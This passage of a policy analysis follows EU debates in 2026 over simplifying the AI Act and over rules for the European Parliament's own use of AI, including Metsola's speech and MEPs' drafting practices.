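About 89% of the MEPs who took part supported Parliament's position in March, but only about 65% supported the final deal. Much of the discontent came from groups that wanted more deregulation. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), said his group would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. Pisonero Hernández reports that Renew, McNamara's own group, also thought the simplification did not go far enough, as did two groups further to the right, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations. The Patriots tried to have plenary reject the deal but lost by 468 to 135.

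The Greens and the Left objected from the other side, saying that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had not needed to reopen the AI Act, though they welcomed the ban on nudifier apps. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that digital-rights groups thought the EU's wider deregulation drive, which also covers data protection, went too far, while industry found it too slow.

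McNamara answered that the omnibus gave companies legal certainty by extending some deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture and strengthening protections where possible". This is a good argument for the delay, because without it companies would have had to meet high-risk duties before the standards for meeting them were finished, and not all the authorities would have been ready to enforce those duties. It is a weaker argument for the changes unrelated to late standards, such as the softer duty on staff training.

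Kokalari defended the same law differently, telling plenary that the EU was "pressing the pause button" on the Act and cutting bureaucracy so that people could build technology companies in Europe and keep them there. When the committees voted in March, she had said that Europe should make AI easier to use and "not punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Her argument is similar to the concern Metsola expressed in Madrid.

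McNamara describes the law more accurately. The bans stayed in place, as did the rules for general-purpose models, and White & Case advised clients that the later deadlines do not "materially reduce the work required". Raposo makes the same point as a criticism, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and saying that Brussels has only given itself more time. Anyone who thinks the high-risk duties are too heavy has good reason to be disappointed, because most of them will take effect unchanged in December 2027.

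The most specific objection concerns workers. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows what went wrong. They argue that removing machinery from the Act's direct scope leaves protections against such failures uncertain until August 2028, and that technical standards cannot replace legal rights.

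The omnibus addresses part of this concern. The Commission's new machinery requirements must reflect those in the AI Act, including the ones on record-keeping, and are due on the same date as the rules for other products. A brake meant to prevent collisions still counts as a safety component under the narrower definition. But the protection now depends on the Commission writing further rules on time, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. Late preparation was the reason for the omnibus, so Ståhl and Romani are right to be uneasy about relying on further rules.

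### Competing in AI and slowing it down

On 26 August 2026, a month after the omnibus took effect, Metsola spoke about AI at the Rimini Meeting, an annual political and cultural event in Italy. "We can compete, we must compete," she said in Italian, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue: Metsola, sia protagonista rivoluzione tech, no spettatori su AI*. She did not want Europe to be a spectator in the global race, and said it could give the debate a soul, with a perspective that was neither American nor Chinese. She also said that people must remain the ultimate purpose.

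At Rimini, Metsola's example of a rule that backfires was the EU's new packaging law. Euractiv's *Metsola begrüßt Melonis „gesunden Menschenverstand“* reports that she said it placed counterproductive burdens on small and medium-sized companies. Neither account has her mentioning the AI Act, although a recent law had simplified it by then and she could easily have cited either one to make a point about AI regulation. She still combined competition with human values in the speech, as she had in 2021, but it is unclear which rules she thought would achieve both.

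Three weeks later, in her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of the most advanced "frontier" AI models because of their disruptive potential. She promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the EU would also bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them set the pace.

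MEPs took up the issue in the October debate. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to a warning by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, which von der Leyen had echoed. Kokalari said the Greens and Socialists were on a "different planet" for wanting more rules when Europe's developers already trailed American and Chinese ones. McNamara wanted talks with China as well as the United States. Axel Voss, who belongs to the EPP like Kokalari and Metsola, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market. Metsola's membership of the EPP is therefore weak evidence of her own position on the issue.

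Metsola is not known to have replied publicly to von der Leyen's call. Her insistence at Rimini that Europe must compete is weak evidence of reluctance, because she said it before the address and could want European companies to catch up while the leading developers slow down. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that she gave this warning in November, but it was about how Parliament itself uses AI.

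## Rules for Parliament's own use of AI

A president has far more influence over how Parliament itself uses AI than over the AI Act. The Bureau, which Metsola chairs but where she has only one of 15 votes, can decide which AI tools staff may use and on what conditions, without going through a rapporteur or trilogue.

Binding MEPs is harder than binding staff, because MEPs answer to voters rather than to the institution, and Parliament's rules of procedure govern most of what they do with a bill. To change those rules, the Constitutional Affairs Committee prepares an amendment and plenary adopts it by a majority of all MEPs, at least 361 of 720, however many attend. The Bureau could give MEPs a chatbot fairly easily, but it therefore probably could not make them disclose that they had used it.

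### Staff rules, disabled features and a new platform

Parliament's rules for staff date from April 2024. Staff must put an "AI-assisted" label on anything they produce or modify with AI, according to TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop*, and must keep sensitive information out of public AI tools. MEPs do not have to disclose that AI wrote their amendments, questions or speeches. Metsola was President when the staff rules took effect, but press accounts do not credit her with them or name the body that adopted them.

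Early in 2026, Parliament's administration answered a survey by COSAC (2026), the conference of EU affairs committees from parliaments across the EU. It was one of seven respondents, out of 36, that named the lack of a formal AI policy, or the difficulty of adopting one, as a main challenge. It was also one of ten with a dedicated AI team, and it had trained its staff. Seven respondents, including the French Senate and Spain's Cortes, had trained their elected members too.

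In February 2026, Parliament's IT services switched off the AI features built into official laptops, tablets and other devices. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that they had concluded they could not guarantee where the data would go. The support desk told staff that some features, such as those that summarise emails, used cloud services for tasks that a device could handle locally. It thought it safer to keep the features off until it knew how much data the providers received. Officials called the measure temporary, and it did not affect ordinary email and calendar applications. This looks like a routine security decision, and there is no sign that Metsola made it.

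The next warning was about the quality of legislation. At a meeting in July 2026, several committee chairs complained that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that they became suspicious because of a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that do not exist. The invented laws are the best evidence, since human drafters rarely make that mistake. The surge could have other causes, such as a heavier legislative programme.

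The chairs asked the secretary-general, who runs Parliament's administration, to draw up guidelines. They heard that the Constitutional Affairs Committee might do this instead.

Benifei, one of the AI Act's rapporteurs, said that MEPs "must lead by example" as the Act's transparency rules took effect. His argument was political, since the Act probably doesn't require MEPs to disclose much. It requires labels on AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An MEP who reads an AI-written amendment before signing it would have a good case for exemption.

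By then, about 2,100 people, 20% of Parliament's staff, were using AI every day, though this figure doesn't measure how many amendments the tools produced. Parliament responded with the EPGenAI Hub, an official platform where users choose a model based on how sensitive their task is. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small run inside Parliament's own systems, while more powerful services such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet run outside. Parliament was testing the Hub in July and thought it might begin the rollout in September. In November, Stanciuc still described it as something Parliament was building.

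The Hub should help with the problem that led the IT services to disable the built-in features, because a confidential draft stays in the building if the model runs on Parliament's own machines. But users have to choose one of those models, and they may be tempted by stronger ones outside. The Hub does much less for the committee chairs, because a model running on Parliament's machines can still invent a law. It may also increase the number of AI-written amendments by making AI easier to use, and one workshop promised to help staff "work smarter and faster".

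The published accounts do not credit Metsola with the staff rules or the Hub. She may have helped approve the Hub through the Bureau, but that is only an inference from the Bureau's powers.

### Metsola's speech of 4 November 2026

At an event in Parliament on the use of AI in its work, Metsola said that drafting an amendment with AI's help "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague" (Griera, 2026, *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws*). She also said, of legal research, that answers from an AI model do not relieve MEPs of the need for judgement and critical thinking when a decision is difficult (Le Monde Informatique, *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*).

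She also said that people should be told when AI has played a part in lawmaking, because voters must be able to see who is responsible for a decision and hold them to account. She told MEPs that this responsibility stays with elected members.

Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* that Metsola accepts AI can help draft amendments. Some headlines, including this one, made her speech sound like a call to stop using AI for drafting, but her objection was to treating the draft as the whole job. This makes sense because most amendments are opening bids in a negotiation between political groups. An MEP who has not thought through the text will struggle to defend it or to know which parts to give up.

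Metsola's remarks on disclosure are more significant because they go beyond what Parliament requires of MEPs. But she does not call for a binding duty in any report of the speech, so she may have meant voluntary guidance.

The speech is better evidence of Metsola's own view than her statements at the AI Act votes, because the plenary had not yet taken a position that she had to present. But she was still speaking as head of the institution, and the administration announced similar guidelines at the same event. She also risked little by telling politicians to think for themselves. Her request for openness from lawmakers is compatible with her calls for lighter rules on business, since it would cost companies nothing.

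Alessandro Chiocchetti, who had run Metsola's private office before the Bureau appointed him secretary-general in 2022, told the event about an MEP who had obtained legal advice from ChatGPT. The advice was wrong, and Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it.

Chiocchetti concluded that MEPs themselves must go on drafting and reviewing laws, though AI could help staff sort through thousands of amendments. The French National Assembly and Senate already use it for that. He said that the administration would soon present new guidelines to Parliament's leadership, based on three principles:

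- Be open about using AI.
- Never put sensitive documents into a public tool.
- Check all AI output before it goes out.

The last principle applies to Chiocchetti's example and may be the hardest to follow. An MEP who asks a chatbot for legal advice usually cannot answer the question themselves, so they are badly placed to check the reply. Parliament's lawyers then spend two days checking what took the MEP a few minutes to get, an imbalance that someone could also exploit on purpose. In the COSAC survey, the Italian Senate listed "procedural obstruction" among the possible misuses of AI.

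The administration is also revising the 2024 staff rules. As of early December 2026, the leadership was not known to have approved the guidelines for MEPs.

### How far MEPs should go

Barry Andrews, an Irish MEP from Fianna Fáil, a party in the Renew group, has made the most detailed attempt to set limits on MEPs' use of AI. The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEP proposes AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* reports that he circulated a draft policy to his party colleagues in Parliament in June 2026. The draft, which he wrote with the help of AI, is his own proposal and not an agreed party position.

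| Task | Andrews's draft policy |
|---|---|
| Deciding how to vote | Restricted |
| Speeches in Parliament | Restricted |
| Quotes for press releases, published opinion pieces | Restricted |
| Parliamentary questions | Restricted, but AI may "assist" with drafting |
| Correspondence | Restricted with constituents, but AI may "assist" with drafting |
| Amendments and briefings | AI may "assist" with drafting |
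| Summaries of public documents, policy options, social media content, counterarguments | Acceptable |

Andrews justified the restrictions by arguing that speaking in Parliament, deciding on legislation and communicating with constituents are essential to democracy. He repeated the argument in July, calling such work "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform". He also said he fully understood why colleagues used AI, given their workload, and that it was their choice.

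His draft is unclear in the middle of the table, where questions and correspondence are both restricted and open to assistance, because the rules there depend on what "assist" means. If an MEP gives a chatbot two sentences of instructions and changes a few words of the result, one person could reasonably call that assistance and another could call it handing over the job. He also allows help with amendments, which worried the committee chairs most.

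The main argument for using AI is that it saves time. In the COSAC survey, 24 of the 33 parliaments and chambers that answered the question on benefits reported saving time on drafting or research. MEPs have to read long technical texts, often in a second language, and a tool that explains a bill quickly may leave them more time for the debates Metsola wants them to have. MEPs have also never written everything themselves. Assistants draft amendments and cabinets write speeches, as Metsola's cabinet did for Vice-President Ștefănuță in Geneva. People who object to AI-written speeches therefore need to explain why using a chatbot is worse than using a speechwriter.

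The case for restricting AI is stronger for amendments and legal advice than for speeches. A human assistant can explain where a claim came from and may lose their job for inventing a law. Assistants also work slowly enough to limit how many amendments an office can produce. AI mostly removes that limit, and much of the time an MEP saves becomes extra work for translators, lawyers and colleagues. A bad speech mainly embarrasses the person who reads it out. Voters may still want to know whether AI wrote it, which is a reason for disclosure rather than a ban.

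On 12 November, eight days after Metsola's speech, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and the EU's institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, as The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports. Haberler's *Avrupa Parlamentosu yapay zekada insan denetimi çağrısını 405 oyla kabul etti* (2026) notes that the resolution is not binding. It came from the Constitutional Affairs Committee, whose rapporteur was Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek EPP member, according to the European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

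In the resolution, MEPs accepted that AI can help with evidence for policy and with simplifying and evaluating EU law. They insisted that it must never replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. According to EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026), they also wanted the EU institutions' use of AI to be "human-centred, subject to human oversight, and aligned with EU values".

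The resolution is close to what Metsola had said, but it settles little of the disagreement, since hardly anyone proposes that software should cast an MEP's vote. An amendment that AI wrote and an MEP signed after a quick look is a harder case. Both sides could cite the resolution in their favor, because a human did take responsibility.

The resolution also called for new fundamental rights, a reform of European electoral law, and an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications. Members could have opposed it over any of these, so the vote does not measure support for limits on MEPs.

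Two of its requests directly concern Parliament's administration. MEPs wanted the EU institutions to prioritise European AI tools, but the Hub relies heavily on American models. Parliament's press service had said in July that the choice of models was under review and that European ones were becoming available through cloud providers under contract to the Commission.

MEPs also proposed a "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would support committees at no extra cost. Under Kefalogiannis's draft of March 2026, the observatory could help monitor the effects of AI systems that Parliament itself uses, but would have no regulatory or enforcement powers. His draft did not require MEPs to disclose their use of AI.

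The Constitutional Affairs Committee would have to take up any such duty. The 405 votes for the resolution would have been enough to change the rules of procedure, but some MEPs who endorsed human responsibility in general might be less willing to label their own speeches.
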